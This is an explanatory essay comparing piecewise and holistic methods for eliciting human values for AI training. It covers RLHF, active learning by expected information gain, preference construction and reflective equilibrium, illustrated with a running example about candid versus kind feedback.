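# Eliciting human values for AI: one ambiguity at a time, or revised as a whole

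## What piecewise and holistic elicitation mean

Value elicitation means asking people what they want from an AI system and turning their answers into something developers can train the system on. People usually leave things out, use one word for several things, or approve of a rule and then of an exception to it. There are two broad ways to handle these problems. Piecewise elicitation resolves each unclear point with a well-chosen question, keeps the answer, and moves on to the next. Holistic elicitation treats everything the person has said as open to revision and looks for the set of judgements and principles that fits together best, an idea taken from reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy.

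### How a system learns from comparisons

Preference learning means fitting a model of what people want to their choices, ratings or statements. For language models, the best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a reward model, which outputs a single number for any prompt and answer. Third, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. RLHF is now only one stage of training. It mostly shapes style and the subtler preferences that nobody knows how to write down as a test, while another stage rewards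 models for solving problems whose answers a program can check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists expert raters, other AI systems and automatic verifiers as alternatives to ordinary annotators for making the comparisons, and the choice among them determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

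P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Suppose r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. Fitting runs the formula backwards. If people pick A three times out of four, the gap that best explains their choices is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. With thousands of pairs, an optimiser adjusts the reward model's parameters until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible.

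A score gap alone doesn't show how strong a preference is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general form of the same model, with a multiplier on the scores. When the multiplier is zero, people choose at random; as it grows, they almost always choose the better option. So 73% could reflect a mild preference that people report faithfully or a strong one that they report carelessly, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

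If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences, because the three gaps between scores add up to zero and cannot all be positive. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this limitation of using a single score as a reason to model preferences as a game instead. The reward model also has to extrapolate to any kind of answer that the comparisons did not cover. Lambert points out that the fitting treats each label as independent of the last, although a person's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row.

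### Candid and kind

Suppose Dana wants her assistant to be both candid and kind. She shows it a short story she wrote and gets two replies to compare. The blunt one says the ending fails and explains why. The gentle one praises the dialogue and adds that the ending might be worth another look. Dana picks the gentle reply.

Her choice is ambiguous, meaning that it supports two or more incompatible readings of her values. She may put kindness above candour in general, or only for things she makes for pleasure. Or she may have found the gentle reply candid enough, since it did mention the ending. Each reading predicts something different about the next case.

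The next day Dana asks for comments on a job application, and this time she picks the blunt reply. Asked for a general rule, she writes that the assistant should never soften the truth to spare her feelings. Unless she considered the gentle reply about the story candid, this rule contradicts her choice of that reply, and at least one of them has to change.

A simple reward model handles this badly. Suppose it gives every blunt reply a score equal to its weight for candour and every gentle reply a score equal to its weight for kindness. Let d be the kindness weight minus the candour weight. The model gives Dana's choice about the story a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−d)) and her choice about the application a probability of 1/(1 + exp(d)). The product of the two is largest when d is zero, so the best-fitting model gives each choice a probability of one half, even though Dana had a preference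 both times. A richer model could fit both choices by treating stories and applications differently, but the two choices don't show which difference mattered to her. It could be the stakes, the pleasure or who else would read it.

Neither model can use her rule, because the rule is not a comparison. Some newer work tries to use such material. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses a language model to derive separate principles from the reasons people give for their comparisons and from their free-text statements of how AI should behave in general.

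Annotators may also interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean "informative" to one annotator, "emotionally supportive" to another, and "actionable" to a third. People who disagree for this reason are answering different questions. Checking each person for consistency won't reveal this, since someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" is consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a model of choice that suits Dana's case, in which people judge the options separately under each value they care about, trade off the values where they can, and only then decide. On that account, Dana may have made a separate trade-off in each of two settings without ever changing her mind, and the comparisons recorded only the results.

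### Three decisions under two labels

A commitment is any judgement or principle that a person currently accepts. Dana's choice about the story, her choice about the application and her rule are all commitments.

A piecewise interviewer would ask Dana whether she wants flaws in creative work pointed out plainly, record her answer, treat the question as settled, and move on to job applications. A holistic interviewer would show her all three commitments together and ask which should give way. This contrast combines three decisions that a designer can make separately.

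One choice is how to present the questions. Dana can see each pair of replies on its own, or she can see the story, the application and the rule on the same page.

Another is how much of the learned model an answer changes. If the system keeps a separate rule for each topic, Dana's answer about stories changes only the rule for stories. If it keeps one reward model with shared parameters, the same answer also shifts its predictions about applications, condolence letters and everything else it scores.

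The remaining decision is whether earlier answers can be revised. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects to judging an AI system only by the preferences people express while using it, because this favours earlier or momentary states of mind. A person may later regret what they asked for, or come to approve of something that annoyed them at the time. The paper proposes also testing whether the person, with the preferences they hold at the end, still supports the whole course of events. This test makes little sense if the person's first answer was final.

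A procedure can be piecewise in one of these respects and holistic in another:

| Procedure | Questions | What an answer changes | Earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted interview with one rule per topic | One at a time | One rule | Closed |
| Standard RLHF | One comparison at a time | The whole reward model | Closed |
| Settings page with twenty switches | All in view | One switch | Open |
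| Reflective equilibrium | Considered together | Any judgement or principle | Open |

Standard RLHF, the most common method, is an odd case because it is partly holistic and partly piecewise. Training is holistic in that every label affects the same shared parameters, and a later label can outweigh an earlier one. But the person is still treated piecewise, since nobody tells Dana that her two choices conflicted or asks what she would like to do about it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) combines the two approaches differently. A language model leads each user through a turn-by-turn reflective dialogue, in which the user can keep refining how the AI should act. This produces a separate reward model for each user.

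In the older literature, decision researchers use "holistic" differently. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, criticise "wholistic" measures, which ask for one overall verdict on a complicated thing, such as the dollar value of a wetland, instead of building the verdict up from its parts. Dana's choice between two whole replies is holistic in that sense even if the interviewer never lets her revisit it.

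### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the method in the 1950s to explain what could justify the rules of inductive logic. He argued that we adjust rules and particular inferences to each other until they agree. John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which applied it to morality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person starts from considered judgements, meaning judgements made while well informed, calm and without a stake in the result, and looks for general principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgement clash, the person may revise either, and equilibrium is reached when they no longer clash. In narrow reflective equilibrium, the principles must match the initial judgements, with only small irregularities smoothed out.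 Wide reflective equilibrium also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about people and society, and it leaves every judgement open to revision. Rawls called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", and he doubted that anyone could survey all the principles and arguments. Philosophers dispute whether reaching equilibrium justifies the resulting views.

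Fitting a reward model resembles the narrow form, because the labels stay fixed and the model smooths over the noise in them. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) claims a closer resemblance to the wide form. It treats comparison data and draft principles as the considered judgements, and the continual revision of a model's training and policies as the back-and-forth adjustment. This is a fair description of what developers do, but it fits annotators much less well. In standard RLHF, annotators supply judgements without seeing what principles anyone drew from them, so they have nothing to adjust.

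### Are preferences found or constructed?

An interviewer may be uncovering preferences that people already have or helping to construct them. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The first two illustrate the view that preferences already exist, on which Dana has a view about candour and kindness and a good question uncovers it, with or without some error. *Knowing What You Want* (1988) calls this an article of faith among people who study judgement, and says it implies that methods of questioning are neutral tools. The third umpire illustrates the view that preferences are constructed, on which Dana forms her view while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic favours this view because,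 in experiments, two formally equivalent ways of asking produced opposite rankings. Gregory and colleagues conclude that people who design surveys of hard-to-price goods should work as architects, who help respondents build their values, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover existing ones.

The dispute is partly about how often people construct preferences and how often they already have them. *The Synthesis of Preference* accepts that people often construct preferences, but holds that a great many real-world preferences are stable and that laboratory experiments may overstate the construction. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, the economist Charles Plott took a position in between. His "discovered preference hypothesis" is that people have stable preferences but need practice and incentives to find out what they are. *Preference Discovery* turns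 this idea into a formal theory in which choices mostly come to look consistent as people gain experience. Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' answers on a spectrum, from responses with no preference behind them to settled attitudes. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much a dataset's verdicts can depend on whose answers count as real, though it doesn't prove that the remaining annotators held genuine preferences.

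A contradiction means something different under each view of preferences. If preferences are found, Dana's conflicting answers contain a mistake or a missing detail, and the job is to locate it. If she has to discover them, her earliest answers are probably her worst, which is a reason to let her revise them. If she constructs them, she may have had no earlier preference to recover, and the interviewer's choice of what to put side by side helps shape her values.

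### What each side must show

The case for piecewise elicitation depends on being able to resolve ambiguities separately. Settling what Dana wants for her stories should seldom change the right answer about her job applications, and her answers should stay the same long enough to be worth keeping. Where either condition fails, defenders have to argue that the resulting errors do less harm than asking people to revisit earlier answers, which takes time and gives the interviewer more chances to influence them.

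The case for holistic elicitation depends instead on commitments being so interdependent that settling them separately goes wrong often enough to matter. Its defenders must also define "fits best" precisely enough that someone could compute or at least recognise it, and offer a procedure that finds the best fit without wearing people out. Their hardest task is to show that a person who revises ten commitments in one sitting has clarified their values rather than been led to new ones. On the constructed view, it is not obvious what evidence could distinguish the two.

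Since the labels cover three decisions, piecewise elicitation may be better for some and holistic elicitation for others. For instance, evidence that one answer should update the whole reward model doesn't show that Dana should have to rethink her whole outlook whenever she answers a question.

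## The case for resolving ambiguities one at a time

Most people can say which of two replies they prefer in a few seconds, but few could write down everything they want from an AI system. Citing this difference, defenders of piecewise elicitation argue that settling one unclear point at a time is easier for the person answering and takes surprisingly few questions.

### Easy to answer and easy to check

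Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people which email addresses a website should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. This person had probably not thought of universities when writing the rule, and a question about a specific address would have revealed the omission. Participants generally found answering a chatbot's questions less mentally demanding than writing out their preferences, especially when they only had to judge examples or say yes or no.

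Separate answers are also easy to check. Suppose the assistant is too harsh about one of Dana's poems. If it keeps one rule per topic, along with the question and answer behind it, Dana can look up the rule for creative work, see what she said, and change it. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriFy, a system that keeps this kind of record for vague words such as "originality". It asks what the user means, turns the answers into short programs that score texts, and shows the steps from the user's original words to each program, so the user can revise any of them. A reward model can't show such steps because its parameters are shared.

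Keeping the rules separate also limits the damage from a bad answer. If Dana answers ten questions and misreads one, the other nine rules are still right, and correcting the tenth doesn't change them.

### How to pick the next question

In active learning, the learner chooses which questions to ask instead of learning from whatever examples it is given. It usually starts with several hypotheses about the person and asks the question it expects will best distinguish between them.

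Take Dana's two choices, the gentle reply about her story and the blunt one about her job application. Suppose the story was a finished piece that she wrote for fun and showed only to friends, while the application was an unfinished draft that mattered a great deal and that strangers would read. Four hypotheses fit both choices. Dana may want bluntness when the stakes are high, when she isn't writing for pleasure, when strangers will read the text, or when it is still a draft. They make different predictions about new cases:

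| New case | Stakes | Pleasure | Strangers | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished story, written for fun, entered for a prize worth a year's rent | Blunt | Gentle | Blunt | Gentle |
| A finished poem, written for fun, posted on a public forum | Gentle | Gentle | Blunt | Gentle |
| A finished study plan for a professional exam, which only Dana will read | Blunt | Blunt | Gentle | Gentle |

The learner now scores each case by its expected information gain, which is how much it expects Dana's answer to reduce its uncertainty about her. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, give the standard formula, which in words is

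gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if we knew which hypothesis was true

Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. If p is the probability that Dana says "blunt", the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the learner is already certain of the answer.

Suppose the four hypotheses are equally likely and Dana never makes a mistake. Each hypothesis then determines her answer, so the second term is zero. The prize story splits the hypotheses two and two, so p is 1/2 and the gain is 1 bit. The forum poem splits them one and three, so p is 1/4 and the gain is 0.81 bits. If Dana answered "blunt" for the poem, only the strangers hypothesis would remain, but three times out of four she would say "gentle", which rules out only that hypothesis.

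People do make mistakes. If Dana gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her answer would remain even if we knew her values exactly, so the gain from the prize story falls from 1 bit to 0.53. For the poem, p becomes 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the gain falls to 0.41.

So the learner asks about the prize story, and suppose Dana answers "blunt". By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of that answer under it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Stakes and strangers rise to 45% each, while pleasure and draft fall to 5% each. The learner then scores the questions again. Repeating the prize story would now gain only 0.21 bits, even if Dana's mistakes were independent, whereas the study plan would gain 0.53. If she also answers "blunt" for the study plan, stakes rises to 81%,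 with strangers and pleasure at 9% each and draft at 1%. The learner continues until it is confident enough or runs out of questions.

As Li, Chang and Garcia note, this rule is greedy. It scores each question only by the value of the next answer, so it can pass over a question that is mainly useful for setting up a better one. Still, its choices roughly agree with human judgement. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), an annotator compared 200 pairs of questions without seeing their scores, and in 153 pairs picked the higher-scoring question as better for narrowing the possibilities.

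Measuring questions in bits also leaves out some things that matter to the person answering. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) accounts for the chance that people will answer a question at all, and *Beyond Labels* (2026) divides the expected gain by the effort of answering. Some questions are also informative about things that hardly matter. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask about the food or about the wood of the table, and the wood matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. They therefore value a question by how much they expect its answer to improve the final result.

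By that standard, some ambiguities need no question. If the same reply to Dana's next request is best under all four hypotheses, the assistant can just give it. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise such cases in tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. A model should act if one action suits every remaining reading, ask if none does, and propose changing the constraints if the request is impossible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 92.57% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 failures, 303 came on tasks where it could have acted without asking. This looks fixable. On a separate set of paired tasks, telling the model exactly what its response had to contain raised the share of pairs in which it made both decisions correctly from 76.67% to 98.33%. These were puzzles with computed solutions, though, and no people took part.

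### Ten questions for 1,024 combinations

Suppose there are ten unclear points, each with two equally likely answers, and that we can't predict Dana's answer on one from her answers on the others. Her values could be any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Each correct answer halves the number of possibilities, so one combination is left after ten. No other series of yes-or-no questions could identify her values in fewer questions on average, because picking out one of 1,024 equally likely combinations takes 10 bits and each answer provides at most 1.

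Allowing for mistakes takes more questions. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Asking every question three times and going with the majority raises that to 75%. This takes 30 questions, which is tedious but still far fewer than 1,024.

All this depends on the ten points being independent. Suppose Dana wants blunt criticism only if some praise comes first. Then "blunt or gentle?" has no single answer, and the interviewer has to ask it twice, once with praise and once without. If the right answer on each point depends on two of the others, the interviewer has to ask each question in four settings, for a total of 40 questions. If it depends on all nine others, each question has 512 settings, for a total of 5,120 questions. The piecewise method then has no advantage, since an interviewer could find Dana's favourite with 1,023 comparisons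 between complete combinations.

Dependence also makes settled answers less reliable. If Dana chose "blunt" assuming praise would come first, and later tells the assistant to drop the praise, her earlier answer no longer fits what she wants, and a system that treats that answer as final won't detect the mismatch.

A milder kind of dependence reduces the number of questions needed. Preferences are often correlated, so one answer helps predict the next. If 90% of people answer two questions the same way, the second answer adds only 0.47 bits of information once we know the first. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use this in a system called CAPE. It first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts the user's other preferences from the answers.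 With simulated users, the final responses matched the users' preferences 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for a questioner that Bose and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the learned correlations, while choosing questions adaptively saved about one question per conversation.

This supports asking single questions more than it supports keeping topics separate. CAPE needs few questions because an answer about one topic changes its predictions about others. But it can be wrong about someone with an unusual mix of preferences, and that person may never see a question about the point it got wrong.

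### Teaching language models to ask

The calculation for Dana needed a list of hypotheses and a list of possible questions, and an ordinary conversation comes with neither. A language model can work without these lists by making up questions as it goes. Li, Tamkin and colleagues called this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They prompted GPT-4 to interview people for five minutes and then predict how the same people would judge new cases. The topics were which articles people would like to read, which email addresses a site should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the condition, GPT-4 made up examples for people to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones.

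They tested GATE and alternative methods on 388 people. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the participants' own written descriptions on all three topics, although the sample was too small to establish this for moral reasoning. The later version that Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, emphasized open-ended questions. These beat the alternatives on articles and email addresses but only matched written descriptions on moral reasoning. So the evidence that questioning helps is weakest for moral reasoning, the topic closest to people's values.

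GPT-4 received no special training for this task and did not calculate how informative its questions were. Later systems train models to ask questions, which requires a way to tell good questions from bad ones. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start with a full profile of someone's taste in films and delete facts from it, the most specific first. They then train a model to ask the question that would restore each missing fact. The model learns to ask about genres before directors. Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, have a model hold several conversations with a simulated user who has a known personality. They train it to favour the conversation that was most useful for producing an ideal response over the one that was least useful, and report a 9.32% improvement on standard elicitation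 tasks. Both systems interacted only with simulated users.

Li, Chang and Garcia connect language models directly to expected information gain. They wrote a conventional program that does what the learner did for Dana, then trained a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, to imitate it. In one task, a simulated viewer gives hidden weights to eight attributes of films. The model may ask for ten comparisons between films the viewer has seen, and must then recommend one of 40 others. Recommendations are scored on a scale where 0 is the viewer's favourite and guessing would average about 0.5. The untrained model averaged 0.50, the trained model 0.10 and the program 0.07.

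Training worked best when the model also learned to write down its current beliefs about the viewer. Models that learned only to copy the questions gathered much of the information but often failed to turn it into a good recommendation. The choice of question mattered more here than in CAPE, perhaps because Li, Chang and Garcia drew the viewer's weights independently, leaving no correlations to exploit. The skill did not carry over to a type of task the model had not trained on.

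M R and colleagues went on to test their assistant with people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewarded a small language model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details, up from 27.7% before training. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask questions, so the improvement came from its questions rather than better guessing.

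Then 76 people used the trained and untrained versions in 456 rounds. They saw a photograph and tried to get the assistant to produce a matching image. With the trained version, they answered fewer questions per round (2.81 on average, compared with 4.90), finished sooner, and got closer matches. But the trained version's questions were about 21 words longer, and the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267. The trained version therefore seems to need fewer questions partly because it asks more in each one, which weakens the claim that single questions are easy to answer.

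These participants also had their target on the screen throughout. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether questions can recover what a person already knows, but not of what happens when the person is still working it out. Simulated users have the same limitation, because researchers write the users' preferences in advance. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate different people's answers well for articles and email addresses, but not for moral reasoning. Good results with simulated film viewers are therefore weak evidence about eliciting moral views.

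Asking users about their preferences can make a model's responses worse if the model asks badly. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences led to responses that suited the user less than a generic response would have.

### When moral preferences shift

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) most directly challenges this way of choosing questions. It argues that active learning assumes that preferences are stable, that answers contain little noise, and that the learner has the right kind of model. Moral psychology gives reasons to doubt all three assumptions. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) also questions the standard assumption that people have stable moral preferences, which methods often represent as a sum of features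 with fixed weights.

Keswani and colleagues tested the assumptions on simulated people. Each person compared pairs of cases described by 3 to 15 numerical features, as someone might compare two patients who need the same kidney. In most simulations, the person multiplied each feature by a private weight and chose the case with the higher total. After up to 50 comparisons, the learner predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new ones. One active learner was Bayesian and picked comparisons by information gain. The other picked the comparison its current model was least certain about. The study compared both with random questions and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

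| Simulated problem | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Preferences change after 10 comparisons; 5 features | Bayesian learner back in front within about 10 to 20 more comparisons |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 comparisons; 10 features | Often level or behind |
| Occasional slips, mostly when two cases are close | Bayesian learner ahead even with large errors; the other ahead only with small ones |
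| Weights vary randomly from one question to the next | Level at almost every noise level |
| Person follows if-then rules but the model adds up weights | With few features, level or behind; with many, Bayesian learner slightly ahead |
| Some features interact, or the model lacks some of them | Ahead if there are few such features, with a shrinking lead as the number grows |

Before any change in preferences, both active learners always outperformed random questioning. After a change, an active learner has trouble because it uses old answers both to fit its model and to choose its next question, so it keeps asking about distinctions that mattered to the person before. Random questioning also fits its model to outdated answers, but they don't affect what it asks next. Keswani and colleagues expect an active learner to recover after more than 50 comparisons, but people use active learning because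 they can't ask that many.

Whether well-chosen questions help also depends on the kind of noise. If Dana knows what she wants but sometimes clicks the wrong reply, a well-chosen question still helps. If the importance she gives to kindness changes every time she considers it, there is less of a fixed preference to discover, and well-chosen questions reveal it no faster than random ones.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, studied 404 real people, who changed their answers to repeated kidney cases roughly 6–20% of the time. Apart from the repeated cases, its comparisons were random, so it doesn't show how active learning would have done with the same people. It does show why the problem is hard to fix. Some participants came to rely more and more on the features they cared about most, and their choices alone could not show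 whether they were getting tired or settling on a considered view. A system should ignore the change if they were tired, but follow it if they were settling on a considered view.

### What defenders can reply

The simulated people answered one comparison at a time in every condition, including random questioning, and never saw their earlier answers together. The results therefore count against active learning as a way of choosing questions, but they don't directly support holistic elicitation. In most of the bad cases, active learning lost its advantage over random questions but did no worse than them. It did worse mainly when there were many features and preferences changed late.

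Keswani and colleagues also suggest repairs, such as giving old answers less weight. Suppose Dana has given 20 answers that favour one reading of her values, and then changes her mind. If all answers count equally, it takes 20 opposing answers to cancel the old ones. If each answer counts for only 80% as much as the one after it, the new answers outweigh the old after four. The drawback is that the total weight of Dana's answers never exceeds that of five new ones, however many she gives, so a few careless answers can outweigh all the accurate ones before them.

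Another repair is to give the learner a richer model that allows if-then rules and interacting features. This addresses the mismatch between model and person, but makes it harder to calculate which question to ask next. Most of these repairs also require the designer to know in advance which problem is present. For example, discounting old answers is right for someone whose views have developed, but if the person is merely inconsistent, it throws away evidence that would have averaged out the noise.

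A defender could find out which problem they have by repeating a few old questions. If one question in ten is a repeat, the interview becomes about 11% longer, and when an answer changes, the interviewer can ask Dana why. She might say that she misread the question, that she has changed her mind, or that the two cases differ in a way the system hadn't considered. *Moral Change or Noise?* likewise concludes that elicitation needs people's reasons as well as their choices. This approach keeps most of the appeal of single questions, but recorded answers are no longer final. The interviewer also has to decide how many of Dana's other answers to reopen when one changes.

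## The case for revising values as a whole

When one of Dana's answers changes, a holistic interviewer is willing to reopen any of the others, however long ago she gave them. The philosophical argument for this draws on Goodman and Rawls, and on Norman Daniels, who developed the wide form of reflective equilibrium. They were writing about logic and justice rather than interviews, but applied to elicitation their argument goes roughly like this:

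1. No judgement is beyond revision.
2. What an answer commits a person to depends on their other commitments.
3. So an interviewer who fixes one answer before hearing the rest gives it authority it has not earned.

Besides its two premises, the argument needs the assumption that a judgement gets its authority from holding up when the person compares it with everything else they accept. Without that assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an answer might be open to revision and depend on other answers, yet still be a good one to rely on.

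### Can any judgement change?

Rawls's "provisional fixed points" include the convictions that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even these are called provisional because of a worry that what people accept partly reflects accidents of history and personality. Nobody can reliably tell which of their own convictions arose that way, so anyone who exempts some of them from scrutiny may protect a prejudice.

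If a principle implied that racial discrimination was acceptable, most people would drop the principle. The method lets them do so, even though it treats judgements as revisable. Calling a judgement revisable only means that a good enough reason would overturn it, and for some judgements no such reason may ever turn up.

The philosophers Catherine Elgin and Michael DePaul disagree about how much an early judgement should count once someone has started to theorise, though neither view supports locking in an early answer. Elgin thinks that commitments which seemed plausible at the start should keep some weight, because people can otherwise make their views coherent just by ignoring awkward evidence. DePaul gives them no special weight and allows for something like a moral conversion, in which a person reads Marx or Nietzsche and abandons much of what they used to believe.

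Rawls would also leave out judgements that people make hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgement before considering it. Someone with far-right commitments might also feel somewhat drawn to equality, but not be confident about it. Discarding hesitant judgements would exclude this one before the person had found a principle to support it, and an elicitation system that kept only confident answers would do the same.

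So the premise is sound, but accepting it changes little for an interviewer who resolves one ambiguity at a time. That interviewer can agree that every answer is revisable and still keep each one until Dana gives a reason to reopen it.

### The same answer can mean different things

Suppose Dana's colleague Omar also picks the blunt reply about a job application. Dana picked it because she thinks criticism leads to a better next draft. Omar thinks an adviser owes people the plain truth, whether or not it helps them. Both then read a convincing study showing that people revise more carefully after gentle feedback. Dana now has a reason to switch to the gentle reply, but Omar doesn't. The same choice committed them to different things because they had different beliefs about what feedback is for.

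Some conflicts don't show up in any single answer. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, give the example of someone who prefers apples to prunes, prunes to pears, and pears to apples. Any two of these preferences are fine together, but all three form a circle. Whether the person should give one up depends on a further commitment, that circular preferences are irrational, which rests on theories about rational choice. A familiar argument for that commitment is that such a person, starting with pears, would pay a penny to swap them for prunes, another to swap the prunes for apples, and a third to swap the apples for pears. They would then have the fruit they started with and three pence less.

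Examples like these show that commitments can depend on each other. The case for revising values as a whole also requires that they do so often enough to matter, which the examples don't show. Dana's views on feedback, for instance, probably have no bearing on how she wants her calendar arranged.

### Should the earlier answer win?

If an interviewer treats each of Dana's answers as final, the order of the questions can change what the system records as her values. If the story comes up first, she picks the gentle reply, and her later rule about never softening the truth has to make an exception for stories. If the rule comes first, it stands, and her choice of the gentle reply looks like a mistake. Dana holds the same two commitments either way, and nobody would give the order of the questions as a reason for wanting blunt comments on a story. This is the strongest part of the holistic argument,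 because it works even if Dana's answers are sincere and perfectly stable.

Elgin thinks early judgements deserve some weight, but by "early" she means held before people start theorising. All of Dana's commitments are early in that sense, including the one she happens to mention last, so Elgin's view doesn't justify the closed answer.

Still, "authority it has not earned" goes too far. Every adjustment in reflective equilibrium depends on what the person judges, and a principle that fails to convince them has no effect. Some philosophers therefore read the method as giving each considered judgement a modest authority of its own. Baumberger and Brun require that enough of a person's final commitments have some credibility apart from how well they fit together. On this reading, Dana's answer about her story counts for something as soon as she gives it, but it doesn't override a conflicting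 later answer just because it came first.

Baumberger and Brun also concede that inquiry "cannot but proceed piecemeal". People examine one subject at a time while relying on background beliefs, any of which may need examining later. A holistic interviewer can therefore also ask one question at a time, as long as the answers remain open to revision.

### What the wide form adds

In a narrow equilibrium, Dana might settle on "be blunt when the stakes are high" and trim her general rule to match. In a wide one, she would also consider rival rules, such as "be blunt while the work is still a draft" or "be blunt about everything, but start with some praise". She would weigh the arguments for and against each, including thought experiments that test it. She would also consider what psychologists know about feedback, and her own view of whether an assistant should be more like an editor or a friend.

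Dana could also use what Daniels called a justificatory device, which means choosing principles under conditions she trusts more than any particular principle. The best known is Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their place in it. In an everyday version, Dana could ask what feedback she would want if she didn't know whether her next piece was any good.

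Background beliefs only help if they have independent support. Suppose Dana defends her rule by saying that gentle feedback never helps anyone, but believes this only because she dislikes getting it. Her belief then just repeats her original judgement. Daniels's independence constraint rules out this circularity by requiring background theories to rest on something other than the judgements that already support the principles. He wanted to catch principles that fit someone's judgements by accident. Dana's choices so far fit a principle about stakes and a principle about drafts equally well, and a good theory of why bluntness helps might favour one of them.

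DePaul replied that considering enough cases would also expose an accidental fit. This favors piecewise elicitation, since the active learner's question about a finished story entered for a prize provides such a case, separating the stakes from whether the work is a draft. But questions chosen to separate four principles may never reveal a fifth that nobody had thought of.

A full revision would take Dana a lot of work. She would have to put her judgements into words, collect every principle that could plausibly explain them, hear the arguments about each, and check the background theories for independent support. Whenever she changed something, she would have to recheck whatever depended on it.

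She would also have to decide what she wants from the result. Baumberger and Brun argue that goals such as simplicity, precision and breadth drive people to revise their views, since without such goals they could keep the views they started with. These goals can conflict. A list of twenty exceptions might fit every answer Dana has given but give her assistant little guidance on a new case, while one simple rule would cover new cases but override some of her answers. She could also revise the weight she gives each goal.

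François Schroeter describes a less ambitious process, modelled on Socrates's questioning of his pupils. People make their vague convictions explicit and revise any that conflict, without trying to build a theory or settle their views for good. Dana could do that in an evening, and it's probably closer to what a designer can realistically ask of a user.

### Training a model as reflective equilibrium

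Companies that train language models have the staff and the time for something nearer the full method. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, the philosopher Matthew Brophy argued in 2025 that they already half follow it. Brophy's main example is Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Developers write a set of principles, called a constitution. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of the principles, and then AI feedback based on the same principles takes the place of human comparisons. Brophy matches the parts of reflective equilibrium to AI training like this:

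| Reflective equilibrium | AI training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered first judgements | The raw text a model learns from, prejudices included |
| Considered judgements | Human comparisons of answers, and model answers that developers selected or wrote |
| Principles | Constitutions, the goals behind reward models, and the trained model's general tendencies |
| Background theories | Ethics, law and psychology, but also constitutions and developers' standing instructions |
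| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of feedback, criticism and retraining |

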